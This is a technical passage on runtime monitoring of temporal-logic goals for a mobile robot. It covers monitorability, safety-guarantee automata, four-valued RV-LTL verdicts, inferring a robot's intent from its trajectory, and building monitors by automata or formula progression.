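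The goals at the bottom of the table are both safety and guarantee goals. For example, if a robot has to be in the lab within ten moves, the observer knows by the tenth move whether it got there in time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls a goal *finitary* if some fixed number of steps always settles it. On a finite map, every strongly monitorable goal is finitary. Suppose no fixed number were enough. Then there would be undecided trajectories of every length. The robot has only finitely many possible moves at each step, so it could always choose one that still led to arbitrarily long undecided trajectories. Doing so forever would produce a run that never received a verdict, which contradicts strong monitorability.

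This class depends on the robot always taking another step. Aceto and colleagues allow runs to end, and prove that a perfect monitor then exists only for goals that every run satisfies or that no run satisfies. A perfect monitor would have to give a verdict on a run that ended before its first step. Its verdicts are permanent, so it would have to give the same one on every other run.

### Combining goals and checking them

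Two weakly monitorable goals can have a conjunction that no observer can confirm or refute. Suppose the first goal is "the robot reaches the dock before the lab, or visits the lab infinitely often" and the second is "the robot does *not* reach the dock before the lab, or visits the lab infinitely often". Going straight to the dock confirms the first, and going straight to the lab confirms the second. No run can satisfy the opening clauses of both goals, so a run that satisfies both goals must visit the lab infinitely often. Their conjunction is therefore □◇a, where a means that the robot is at the lab, and every verdict on it is inconclusive. Amjad and colleagues give a similar pair.

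Amjad and colleagues prove that if goals have no ugly prefixes, neither does any finite combination of them using "and", "or" and "not". For a conjunction, start from any trajectory and extend it until there is a verdict on the first goal. If the verdict is "false", the conjunction is false too. If it is "true", extend the trajectory further until there is a verdict on the second goal, which settles the conjunction. Safety and guarantee goals have no ugly prefixes, so obligation goals have none either.

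Bauer proves that deciding whether a formula has ugly prefixes is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves these hardest problems in polynomial time.

His proof takes any formula φ and builds □a ∨ □◇(c ∧ φ), where c is a new label. If no run can satisfy φ, the second half is always false, leaving □a, an ordinary safety formula. If some run can satisfy φ, then a trajectory that has already broken □a is ugly. Deciding whether the new formula has an ugly prefix is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether any run satisfies φ, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Checking whether a formula is a safety formula is just as hard, so restricting attention to safety goals would not make the check easier.

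### How common the problem is

The best-known figure comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's trial on 97 software specifications, in which 44% of the monitors were useless. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, repeated the experiment and noted that the 43 unmonitorable formulas were exactly those whose monitor had a single state. These formulas therefore have no good or bad prefixes. The other 54 have no ugly prefixes, so the "some" and "every" definitions agree on the entire collection, though they differ in theory.

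The formulas come from a survey of patterns that software engineers often use, such as "every request gets a response". The share among robot missions could be higher or lower, depending on how many are patrols.

Mascle and colleagues then applied *robust LTL*, a variant that Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider had introduced, and all 97 formulas became monitorable. Robust LTL grades how badly a run violates a formula. Mascle and colleagues give the example of a drone that should be stable throughout its flight, written □s, where s means "stable". In ordinary LTL, □s is false whether the drone is unstable only at take-off or for the whole flight. Robust LTL replaces the single truth value with four bits, which record whether the drone is stable always, from some time on, infinitely often, and at least once. A flight that is stable throughout has the value 1111, and one that is unstable only at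 take-off has the value 0111.

A monitor sees only part of the flight, so it reports each bit as 1, 0 or undecided:

| What the drone has done so far | Always stable (□s) | Stable from some time on (◇□s) | Stable infinitely often (□◇s) | Stable at least once (◇s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| only stable flight | ? | ? | ? | 1 |
| only unstable flight | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
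| some of each | 0 | ? | ? | 1 |

An ordinary monitor would output "false" at the first wobble and never change it. The robust monitor's output also shows that the drone has since become stable. The robust monitor had more possible outputs than the ordinary one for 76 of the 97 formulas.

But it does not overcome the limits of finite observation. The table's two middle columns, which cover persistence and recurrence goals, contain only question marks. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge that no finite trajectory can distinguish between these goals here.

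The rise from 56% to 100% monitorable also depends on a generous definition, under which a formula counts as monitorable if any trajectory can be extended to one where at least one of the four bits is decided. For the patrol goal □◇a, the first three bits all mean "infinitely often", and the fourth means "at least once". When the robot first enters the lab, the fourth bit changes from "?" to 1, and the other three stay undecided forever. The monitor has confirmed ◇a, as an ordinary monitor for ◇a would have at the same step.

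Negating the goal removes even this information. Robust LTL gives a negated formula the value 0000 if the original has the value 1111, and 1111 otherwise. All four bits of ¬□◇a therefore depend on whether the robot visits the lab infinitely often, so the monitor reports four question marks after every trajectory.

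## How does a safety-guarantee automaton read a trajectory?

The verdict on "reach the lab and never enter the hazard room" is "inconclusive" both before and after the robot reaches the lab. An automaton can distinguish these two situations because its current state can record which parts of the goal the robot has already met. For their 2021 monitor, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan defined a type of Büchi automaton that records this progress, and restricted the robot's possible intents to formulas that such an automaton can represent.

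### Places to visit and places to avoid

Each intent consists of a set of regions to visit, in any order, and a separate set of regions to avoid. The formula joins one "eventually" for each region in the first set to one "never" for each region in the second:

◇g₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇g_N ∧ □¬s₁ ∧ … ∧ □¬s_M

The two sets must not overlap, since no run can both visit a region and never enter it. There must also be at least one region to visit. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan write this condition as N > 1, but they must mean N ≥ 1, because they explain it as requiring a non-empty set and one of their examples has a single destination.

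The paper does not explain why it requires a destination, but a likely reason is that its method compares routes by the cost of completing the goal. A robot that only has to avoid the hazard room has nothing to complete, so the remaining cost is zero in every other cell and the intent gives no reason to expect one direction rather than another. The experiments nevertheless include the intent to avoid every region, because they use every way of dividing the regions into the two sets.

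The form cannot express the order of visits. For example, "first a, then b", or ◇(a ∧ ◇b), doesn't fit it, although Yoon and Sankaranarayanan list this pattern among the common ones for missions. They add that their framework can also handle other conjunctions of safety and guarantee formulas.

### Three kinds of state

A *safety-guarantee automaton* is a Büchi automaton whose states divide into three groups:

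- *transient* states, which are not accepting and may lead to any state;
- *accepting* states, which lead only to accepting states or to the reject state;
- one *reject* state, which leads only to itself.

The automaton starts in a transient or an accepting state. "Transient" is slightly misleading, because the automaton may stay in such a state forever. For the goal ◇a, for example, this happens if the robot keeps moving between cells 4 and 5 and never reaches the lab.

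Planners often use a simpler automaton for guarantee formulas. In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), for example, the accepting states are absorbing, meaning the automaton can never leave them. A safety-guarantee automaton can move from an accepting state to the reject state, so reaching an accepting state does not by itself prove that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

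### Building one for the corridor

The intent ◇a ∧ ◇b ∧ □¬h is to visit the lab and the dock, in either order, and never enter the hazard room. Each of its three parts has a two-state automaton. The automata for ◇a and ◇b work as before, and the one for □¬h starts in its accepting state and leaves it permanently if it reads h.

Running all three side by side gives a *product* automaton, whose state is a triple with one state from each part. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 triples. The robot has entered the hazard room in four of them, so no continuation can satisfy the formula, and we can merge these four into a single reject state. Of the other four, only the one in which the robot has visited both places is accepting, and the remaining three are transient.

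| State | Type | On reading a | On reading b | On reading h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing visited | transient | lab visited | dock visited | reject |
| lab visited | transient | no change | both visited | reject |
| dock visited | transient | both visited | no change | reject |
| both visited | accepting | no change | no change | reject |
| reject | reject | no change | no change | no change |

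Yoon and Sankaranarayanan state as a lemma that every formula of their form has a safety-guarantee automaton, and they sketch a proof using the same product. They don't mention merging the reject states, which is necessary because the definition allows only one.

The product counts a triple as accepting only if all three parts are in accepting states at once. This rule is wrong for Büchi automata in general. The automaton for □◇a is in its accepting state only when the robot is in the lab, and the one for □◇b only when it is at the dock. Both automata accept a patrol between the two rooms, but they are never in accepting states at the same time, so their simple product would reject it. The usual remedy is to add a counter that tracks which automaton must reach an accepting state next.

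The parts of a safety-guarantee automaton don't need the counter. Once the automaton for ◇a reaches its accepting state, it stays there, and the automaton for □¬h accepts only if it never leaves its accepting state. So if every part accepts, they are all in accepting states together from some step onward. *Automata-based Quantitative Verification* (2020) proves in general that the simple product of a safety automaton and a guarantee automaton works without the counter.

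The automaton has one state for each subset of the N target regions that the robot may have visited so far, which makes 2^N states. The full set is the accepting state, and the other 2^N − 1 are transient. If there are also regions to avoid, a single reject state brings the total to 2^N + 1, however many such regions there are, because entering any of them leads to that state. For example, a task with ten regions to visit and at least one to avoid needs 1,025 states.

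A deterministic automaton with a reject state needs at least this many states, because any two different subsets of visited regions leave the robot with different visits to make. If the order were fixed, the automaton would need far fewer, since it would only have to track how far along the list the robot had got. For ten regions, it would need 12 states, including the reject state.

The Spot library can translate formulas into automata. According to its guide *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, one option guarantees the smallest deterministic automaton for any obligation formula, a class that includes all the intents considered here.

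### A trajectory, step by step

Suppose the robot walks from cell 5 to the lab, crosses to the dock, comes back along the corridor and enters the hazard room. The table gives the automaton's state after it reads each cell's label.

| Step | Cell | Label | Automaton state | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 5 to 9 | none | nothing visited | transient |
| 5 | 10 (lab) | a | lab visited | transient |
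| 6–14 | 9 to 1 | none | lab visited | transient |
| 15 | 0 (dock) | b | both visited | accepting |
| 16–24 | 1 to 9 | none | both visited | accepting |
| 25 | hazard room | h | reject | reject |
| 26 onwards | any | any | reject | reject |

The automaton changes state only three times in 25 moves. If the robot had turned back at step 24 and stayed out of the hazard room forever, the automaton would have remained in its accepting state and accepted the run.

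### Combining the map and the automaton

The automaton records what the robot has done, but working out how much of the task remains also requires the robot's position on the map. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan therefore combine the automaton and the map into a product whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. A move between pairs requires a move on the map and a matching transition in the automaton, and it has the same weight as the move on the map. The corridor has 12 cells, including the hazard room, and the automaton has 5 states, so there are 60 pairs.

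As written, their definition does not work on the corridor. It lets the robot leave a cell only if the automaton has a transition for one of that cell's labels, so the robot could never leave cells 1 to 9, which have no labels. It also fails when a cell has two labels. If the lab were also hazardous, a path could use the label a and ignore h. Both problems are solved if the automaton reads the cell's whole set of labels, which may be empty. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan avoid them in their 2023 paper by allowing at most one label per cell and skipping the unlabelled cells.

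The 2021 product also reads the label of the cell the robot is *leaving*, so the automaton registers the visit to the lab one move late. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025) uses the label of the cell the robot is *entering*, as does the table above. With this convention, the automaton has to read the starting cell's label before the first move, or it will not register that a robot started in the lab.

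### The cost of completing the goal

The distance from a given cell to satisfying a formula is the length of the shortest path through the product to any accepting pair. From cell 5, with nothing visited, the robot needs five moves to reach one end of the corridor and ten more to reach the other, so the distance is 15. If labels were read when the robot left a cell, the distance would be 16, because the robot would have to make one more move before the last visit counted.

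Yoon and Sankaranarayanan compute these costs with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths when no move has a negative cost. They add one artificial destination, connect every accepting pair to it with a zero-cost move, and run the algorithm backwards from there. At each step, the algorithm picks the unsettled pair with the lowest known cost, fixes that cost, and checks whether any pair that leads into it can reach the destination at a lower cost by going through it. A single run gives the cost from every pair. Pairs with no path to the destination, such as all those in the reject state, have infinite cost.

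The running time is O((|δ| + |S|) log |S|), where |S| is the number of pairs and |δ| is the number of moves between them. The corridor's map has 25 moves, counting each direction separately and including waiting in the three rooms. Each is possible in all five automaton states, so the product has 125 moves. The largest case that Yoon and Sankaranarayanan timed, a grid of 100 by 100 cells with a 32-state automaton, has 320,000 pairs.

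Kamale and colleagues search from the robot's position and create pairs only as the search reaches them, instead of building the whole product. An estimate of how far the automaton is from accepting guides the search. This saves time and memory but doesn't guarantee the shortest path. The method also suits a planner better than a monitor, because a planner needs only one good path from one starting point. A monitor has to compare all the cells the robot could have moved to, and Dijkstra's backward pass computes the distances from all of them together.

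A more serious limitation of the 2021 method is that it always computes the cost from the automaton's initial state, even if the robot has already completed part of the task. The table compares this restarted cost with the true remaining cost on the trajectory above, with labels read on entry in both cases.

| Step | Cell | True remaining cost | Cost restarted from the initial state |
|---|---|---|---|
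| 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 (lab) | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 0 (dock) | 0 | 10 |
| 24 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| 25 | hazard room | infinite | infinite |
| 26 | 9 | infinite | 11 |

Between steps 5 and 10, the robot takes the shortest route from the lab towards the dock, but its restarted cost rises from 10 to 15, as if the robot were moving away from its goal. At step 26, the robot is back out of the hazard room and the restarted cost is finite again, even though the run has already violated the formula.

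Restarting the automaton makes some sense if the intent is short-term and the robot may have only just adopted it, and Yoon and Sankaranarayanan describe intents as current or short-term. Restarting works poorly for following a longer mission. Their 2023 monitor instead carries the possible automaton states forward as the robot moves.

A finite cost does not always mean that the robot can satisfy the formula, either. Suppose the robot could not wait at the dock, and the only way out was a chute into the hazard room. It could still visit the lab and then the dock, at a cost of 15, but its next move would lead to the reject state. *Relating Hierarchy of Linear Temporal Properties to Model Checking* (Černá and Pelánek, 2003) explains that finding a path to an accepting state is enough if the automaton can never leave its accepting states. Otherwise, there must also be a loop on which the robot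 can stay among accepting states forever. In the original corridor such a loop always exists, because a robot that has just completed its visits can step back to the previous cell and pace between the two.

### Why "infinitely often" does not fit

A safety-guarantee automaton can leave its accepting states only by moving to the reject state. It therefore can't leave and re-enter them on every round of a patrol the way the two-state automaton for □◇a does.

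No safety-guarantee automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy □◇a, however its states are chosen. Suppose one with n states did, and suppose the robot goes to the lab, walks to the dock, waits there for n steps, and repeats this forever. The automaton must accept this run, so from some step onward it is always in accepting states. During the next full wait at the dock, it reads b n times in a row. Because it has only n states, it must return to a state it has already been in during that wait. If the robot then stayed at the dock forever, the automaton could keep repeating this loop of accepting states, and it would accept a run with only finitely many visits to the lab.

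The definition admits ◇□a because it does not require the automaton to be deterministic. The nondeterministic automaton for ◇□a obeys all the rules once the paths that get stuck lead to a reject state. But reaching its accepting state reflects only a guess that the robot will stay in the lab from then on. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan contrast ◇□a with the intents that their automata can signal, so they presumably have deterministic automata in mind.

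A deterministic safety-guarantee automaton accepts a run exactly when the run reaches an accepting state at some step and never reaches the reject state. The first condition is a guarantee property and the second is a safety property, so these automata represent only conjunctions of the two. They exclude even some obligation goals, such as "reach the lab, or never enter the hazard room". A robot that paces between cells 4 and 5 forever satisfies this goal, so the automaton must reach an accepting state while the robot is pacing. If the robot then enters the hazard room, it can satisfy the goal only by visiting the lab later, and the automaton would have to return to a transient state until that visit. Sankaranarayanan lists the restrictive language for intents as a drawback of the method in his slides, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*.

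## What do the accepting and reject states prove?

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan built their 2021 monitor on safety-guarantee automata because, they write, finitely many steps are enough for a robot to signal its likely intent by reaching an accepting state, or to reveal a violation by reaching the reject state. The claim about violations is easier to assess because it concerns the robot's run rather than its purpose, so the answer depends only on the automaton.

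### What the states prove about the run

The automaton can never leave the reject state, so a trajectory that reaches it is a bad prefix and proves that the run violates the formula.

But some violations never lead to the reject state. A robot that paces between cells 4 and 5 forever violates ◇a ∧ □¬h, "reach the lab and never enter the hazard room", while the automaton stays in a transient state. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan's claim therefore holds for forbidden visits but not for required visits that never happen. Even if a one-way door permanently cuts the robot off from the lab, the automaton stays in the same state, because it reads only labels. To detect the violation, the observer also has to consult the map, which shows that the robot can no longer reach the lab.

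An accepting state proves less when the intent includes something to avoid. For ◇a ∧ ◇b, "visit the lab and the dock", no transition leaves the accepting state, so a trajectory that reaches it is a good prefix. If the intent also includes □¬h, "never enter the hazard room", the same trajectory proves only that the robot has made both visits and has stayed out of the hazard room so far. A later step into that room would still lead to the reject state.

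The claim about signalling would be easier to defend if the prohibition on entering the hazard room ended when the robot reached the lab. LTL can express this with the operator U ("until"). The formula ¬h U a means that the robot reaches the lab and does not enter the hazard room before then. Reaching the lab first proves the formula true, whatever the robot does afterwards, and entering the hazard room first proves it false. This formula may also be closer to what an operator means by a short errand, because □¬h forbids the hazard room forever, even after the errand is over.

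The automaton for □¬h alone starts in its accepting state whatever the robot's goal, so being in that state at the start is no evidence of the robot's intent. Suppose a robot sets out from cell 5 to take readings in the hazard room. The automaton stays in its accepting state while the robot moves through cells 5 to 9, and moves to reject only when the robot enters the room. Until then, the automaton is in the state that supposedly signals an intent to avoid the hazard room, even though the robot is on its way there.

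### Presumably true, presumably false

The three-valued verdict on ◇a ∧ □¬h is "inconclusive" both before and after the robot reaches the lab. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". They call the resulting four-valued logic runtime verification LTL (RV-LTL).

RV-LTL still gives good prefixes the verdict "true" and bad prefixes the verdict "false". For any other trajectory, it evaluates the formula as if the run had ended at the last observed step. The verdict is "presumably true" if the formula holds under that assumption and "presumably false" otherwise.

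The formula ◇a is equivalent to "the robot is in the lab now, or ◇a holds from the next step on", and □¬h is equivalent to "the robot is outside the hazard room now, and □¬h holds from the next step on". At the end of the trajectory, there is no next step to check. RV-LTL counts the missing step as a failure for "eventually" and as a success for "always". If the robot has visited neither room, ◇a is therefore "presumably false" and □¬h is "presumably true".

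Bauer and colleagues made the change partly because they wanted a formula and its negation always to have opposite verdicts, but when a formula was "inconclusive", so was its negation. Under RV-LTL, whenever □¬h is presumably true, its negation ◇h is presumably false.

The four verdicts match the three kinds of state as follows:

| State | ◇a | □¬h | ◇a ∧ □¬h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | presumably false | no such state | presumably false |
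| Accepting | true | presumably true | presumably true |
| Reject | no such state | false | false |

*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) gives a general method for formulas about finite sequences, and this method yields the same table. It labels each state of a deterministic automaton by whether the state is accepting and whether it can lead to accepting and non-accepting states. An accepting state that can still lead to a non-accepting state is "presumably true", and one that cannot is "true".

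Amjad and colleagues point out that the extra verdict adds nothing for a pure safety or a pure guarantee formula. The only presumptive verdict for a safety formula is "presumably true", and the only one for a guarantee formula is "presumably false". Both occur for ◇a ∧ □¬h, so here RV-LTL distinguishes a robot that has reached the lab from one that hasn't.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022) calls the corresponding verdicts "temporary" and notes that in general a temporary verdict can change into any other. A safety-guarantee automaton allows fewer changes because it can leave its accepting states only for the reject state, so "presumably true" can become "false" but never "presumably false". The verdict on ◇a ∧ □¬h changes at most twice, from "presumably false" to "presumably true" to "false".

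On every run, the verdict eventually stops changing, and the final verdict is correct. If the robot reaches the lab and never enters the hazard room, the verdict stays at "presumably true" from the time the robot arrives. If the robot never enters either room, the verdict stays at "presumably false". In both cases, the observer cannot tell whether the verdict will change later.

Outside this class of goals, RV-LTL can do worse. Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider consider the formula ◇□a ∨ ◇□¬a in *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL*. In the corridor, it means that the robot eventually stays in the lab for good or stays outside it for good. Suppose the robot steps back and forth between the lab and cell 9 forever. At every step, the trajectory so far ends either in the lab or outside it, so the verdict is "presumably true", yet the infinite run violates the formula. Morgenstern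 and colleagues propose a replacement that gives the same verdicts as RV-LTL for combinations of safety and guarantee formulas, where this problem does not arise.

"Presumably" is still a misleading word. When a robot has walked from cell 5 to cell 9 and is one move from the lab, the verdict on ◇a is "presumably false", just as it would be if the robot had walked the other way. Bauer and colleagues describe the presumptive verdicts in terms of what is likely, but their construction doesn't calculate any probabilities. Amjad and colleagues say that a presumptive answer applies only if execution stops at that point.

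De Giacomo and colleagues monitor processes that do end, such as the treatment of a patient in an emergency ward, and the last temporary verdict becomes permanent when the process ends. An observer who knew that someone had switched the robot off for good could also treat the last verdict as permanent, but would have to learn of the shutdown from something other than the trajectory.

### Eight hypotheses about three rooms

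Accepting states are even weaker evidence when an observer compares several intents. In their experiments, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan use maps with K marked regions, where K is 3 or 5. Their hypothesis set contains 2^K formulas, one for each way of dividing the regions into places to visit and places to avoid.

If we treat the hazard room as a possible destination, the corridor's three labelled rooms give eight hypotheses, one for each set S of rooms the robot could visit. Under the hypothesis for S, the robot eventually visits every room in S and never visits the others. For example, "only a" is the formula ◇a ∧ □¬b ∧ □¬h. Every run satisfies exactly one of the eight.

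The table follows the robot from cell 5 to the lab, then to the dock, then to the hazard room.

| Step | Rooms visited so far | Hypotheses not yet refuted | Hypothesis in an accepting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | all eight | no rooms |
| 5 | a | only a; a and b; a and h; all three | only a |
| 15 | a, b | a and b; all three | a and b |
| 25 | a, b, h | all three | all three |

A visit to a room refutes every hypothesis whose set excludes that room. After the robot has visited v of the three rooms, only hypotheses whose sets contain all v remain. Each of the other 3 − v rooms may or may not be in the set, so 2^(3−v) hypotheses remain. There are eight before any visit, four after the first room, two after the second and one after the third. Moves along the corridor between rooms refute no hypotheses.

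When the robot reaches the lab, the automaton for "only a" enters its accepting state. It would also have done so if the robot had any of the other three remaining intents and had gone to the lab first. A robot that intends to visit all three rooms passes through the accepting states of three other hypotheses on the way, including "no rooms" at the start. The information from the lab visit comes from the reject states, which rule out the four hypotheses that forbid the lab.

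At every step, the only hypothesis in an accepting state is the one whose set contains exactly the rooms visited so far. RV-LTL gives it the verdict "presumably true", except at the very end, and gives the other unrefuted hypotheses the verdict "presumably false". These verdicts amount to presuming that the robot will visit no new rooms. Before the robot has moved, that means presuming it will never visit any room, which is a poor guess if someone has switched it on.

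An observer using logic alone can identify only the full set. Once the robot has been in all three rooms, it has none left to avoid, so reaching the accepting state of "all three" proves that this was its intent. If the robot's intent is "only a", four hypotheses remain however long it waits in the lab. With five regions there are 32 hypotheses, and if the robot carries out a two-region mission perfectly, the observer can never rule out eight of them.

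The paper's definition of an intent excludes "no rooms". Leaving that hypothesis out would reduce the list to seven at the start, but would make no difference after the first visit, which refutes it anyway.

A more consequential omission from the list is indifference to a room. Each of the eight hypotheses makes every room either a destination or forbidden, so they exclude ◇a on its own, the intent of a robot that must reach the lab and may go anywhere else. The paper's general form for intents allows it. With three options for each room (visit, avoid, or don't care), there are 3³ = 27 formulas, including one that requires nothing. Visiting all three rooms refutes every formula that forbids any of them, but 2³ = 8 formulas remain, because each room may have been a destination or a matter of indifference. With this longer list, an observer therefore cannot identify even the intent to visit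 all three rooms.

### Doing something and meaning to do it

So far, a hypothesis has been a statement about the run. But a robot can satisfy a formula without intending to, or violate one it intended to satisfy.

Suppose an operator sends a robot to the hazard room, but it misses the turn at cell 9 and rolls into the lab. The trajectory is a good prefix for ◇a, so the observer has proof that ◇a is true, although reaching the lab was not the robot's goal. Side effects raise the same problem. If c labels the stretch of corridor covered by a security camera, a robot driving through it to the dock satisfies ◇c, whether or not passing the camera is part of its goal.

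*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test to separate intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob could get the money without a fire, he would no longer want to start one, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

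The same test works on the robot and the camera. Suppose a longer route to the dock avoids the camera. Extending the camera's view to cover the longer route would not make that route any better for the robot, so being seen is a side effect. But if the robot could complete its errand at the dock without moving, it would have no reason to go there, so completing the errand is intended.

Ward and colleagues' definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. A broader legal notion, indirect intent, also includes side effects that are almost certain to follow. Under that notion, a robot that knows about the camera would intend to be seen after all, so the answer partly depends on which notion the observer uses.

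A robot can also fail at what it intends. Ward and colleagues describe a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who has a low chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it. The patient dies, but the surgeon intended to save the patient. In the corridor, a robot that intends to avoid the hazard room may still enter it because it slips, misjudges its position, or has a map that shows the room as a storeroom. Reaching the reject state would prove that the robot's run violates □¬h, even though the robot had □¬h as its goal.

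Beliefs matter even when the outcome matches the goal. Ward and colleagues discuss a standard example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally. An observer who inferred from the collision that Louis planned to kill his uncle would be right, even though the collision was not part of the plan.

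A robot's goals can also change during a run. Suppose the robot has orders to visit the lab and the dock and to keep out of the hazard room. It finishes at step 15, and its operator then tells it to inspect the hazard room. The automaton correctly reaches the reject state at step 25 because the run as a whole violates the formula, even though the robot carried out both missions.

### What it takes to get from one to the other

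Ward and colleagues' test depends on what the agent would do if circumstances were different, while a trajectory contains only what the robot did. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) similarly argues that nobody can see or measure an intention, but an observer with both data and a causal model can infer one by reasoning about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

An observer can learn more by interfering than by only watching. Suppose a robot keeps carrying samples to the lab, and someone installs a chute at the dock that delivers them automatically. If the robot stops going, its goal was probably to get the samples delivered, and the visits were only a means. Ward and colleagues show that behaviour reveals an agent's subjective intentions under two conditions. The agent must be "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it still chooses the best action when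 its circumstances change, and it must adapt its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. A robot that kept going to the lab out of habit would fail the first condition.

An observer who only watches has to make assumptions instead. For the reject state to show that the robot was not pursuing a given intent, three things must hold:

- the robot has had the same goal since the automaton started reading;
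- the robot and the observer agree about the map, the labels and the robot's position;
- the robot never does by mistake what its goal forbids.

These assumptions are strong but can be reasonable for a well-tested robot on a short errand. For the accepting state, the observer must also assume that the robot's true intent is on the list of hypotheses, that the robot enters a room only if its intent requires it, and that it will not visit any new rooms. The last assumption is about the future, so no amount of watching can establish it unless the robot has already visited every room.

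Yoon and Sankaranarayanan state some of these assumptions. They assume that the map is fully known and up to date, and they expect the robot to choose an efficient route. If it does not, they write, either the robot is not rational or the observer's model of its goals is incorrect. A reject state likewise means that either the robot is faulty or the observer's hypothesis is wrong.

The monitor also allows for changes of goal. After each step, it divides 30% of the total probability equally among all the hypotheses. With eight hypotheses, each has a probability of at least 0.3/8, or 3.75%, before the next step, even if its automaton has just reached the reject state. The monitor therefore treats a violation as strong evidence against an intent at that moment, but the robot's later moves can outweigh it.

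## What can a monitor conclude about other goals, and what does a model of the robot add?

Safety-guarantee automata represent only goals that combine places to visit with places to avoid. Bauer and colleagues show how to build a monitor that computes a verdict of "true", "false" or "inconclusive" for any LTL formula.

### From a formula to a monitor

To reach a verdict, the monitor has to know whether the trajectory has a continuation that satisfies the formula and whether it has one that violates it. The construction uses one automaton for each kind of continuation:

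1. Build a Büchi automaton for the formula φ and another for its negation ¬φ.
2. For every state of each automaton, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite word at all if it started there. A state passes if it leads to a loop that contains an accepting state. An algorithm can check all the states in linear time.
3. Turn each Büchi automaton into an ordinary automaton for finite words. It keeps the same states and transitions, but now accepts a trajectory if it can end in a state that passed the check. The automaton made from φ then accepts exactly those trajectories that have a continuation satisfying φ.
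4. Make both automata deterministic. Each new state is the set of old states that the automaton could be in after reading the trajectory.
5. Run the two side by side. Output "true" if the automaton for ¬φ rejects the trajectory, "false" if the automaton for φ rejects it, and "inconclusive" if both accept it.
6. Merge states that lead to the same outputs whatever comes next. This gives the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

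For example, the formula ¬h U a requires the robot to reach the lab without entering the hazard room first. Its automaton waits in one state until it reads a, then moves to an accepting state that it never leaves. If it reads h while waiting, it has no transition and gets stuck. The automaton for the negation also waits, but it gets stuck on a and moves to a permanent accepting state on h. Its waiting state is accepting too, because a robot that never reaches the lab violates the formula. Every state of both automata passes the check in step 2, so each automaton accepts a trajectory unless it gets stuck.

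| What the robot has done | Automaton for ¬h U a | Automaton for the negation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| entered neither room | accepts | accepts | inconclusive |
| reached the lab first | accepts | stuck | true |
| entered the hazard room first | stuck | accepts | false |

The finished monitor has three states, one for each row.

Applying the same steps to □◇a produces a useless monitor. The automaton for □◇a can reach its accepting state again from either of its two states, so both pass the check. The automaton for the negation, ◇□¬a, can always stay in its first state, from which the robot could still leave the lab for good. Neither automaton ever rejects a trajectory. Determinising the second one produces two states, but their outputs are always the same, so step 6 merges everything into a single state that outputs "inconclusive". The same happened to 44% of the formulas in Bauer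 and colleagues' trial.

Step 1 can produce automata exponentially larger than the formula, and step 4 can add a second exponential, so the monitor for a formula of length n may need up to 2^(2^O(n)) states. Kupferman and Vardi had already proved that some formulas need a doubly exponential number. In the trial, however, the monitors were much smaller. For the 54 formulas that had a useful monitor, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and each monitor had fewer states than its two Büchi automata together. Where determinising would take too much time or memory, the monitor can instead update the set of possible states after each observation.

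### Why the verdict comes as early as possible

A bad prefix stays bad however the robot continues, so every bad prefix begins with a shortest one. The monitor outputs "false" as soon as it reaches the end of that shortest bad prefix, because step 2 accounts for all possible continuations. It outputs "true" at the end of the shortest good prefix for the same reason.

Some other methods report later, because they wait until the trajectory shows why the formula fails. Bauer and colleagues discuss a formula that becomes □(¬h ∨ ◇false) in the corridor. At every step, either the robot must be outside the hazard room or something impossible must eventually happen. Since the second can't happen, the formula is equivalent to □¬h, and a single step into the hazard room violates it. But after that step, a method that works through the formula piece by piece would wait forever for the impossible event.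 Nobody would write this formula on purpose, but a long specification can contain a contradiction that is much harder to spot.

### Rewriting the formula at each step

An alternative called *formula progression* needs no automaton in advance. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. The main rules are:

- a label becomes "true" if it holds in the robot's current cell and "false" if it does not;
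- ○φ, which means that φ holds from the next step, becomes φ;
- ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ, where φ′ is the rewritten form of φ;
- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ.

For example, the delivery goal □(b → ◇a) becomes ◇a ∧ □(b → ◇a) when the robot picks up a sample at the dock, where the added ◇a is the outstanding delivery. The formula stays the same while the robot crosses the corridor. When the robot reaches the lab, ◇a becomes true and drops out, leaving the original formula. The current formula therefore plays the same role as an automaton's state. It alternates between these two forms for as long as the robot keeps delivering. Each form is true of some runs and false of others, so the verdict is always inconclusive.

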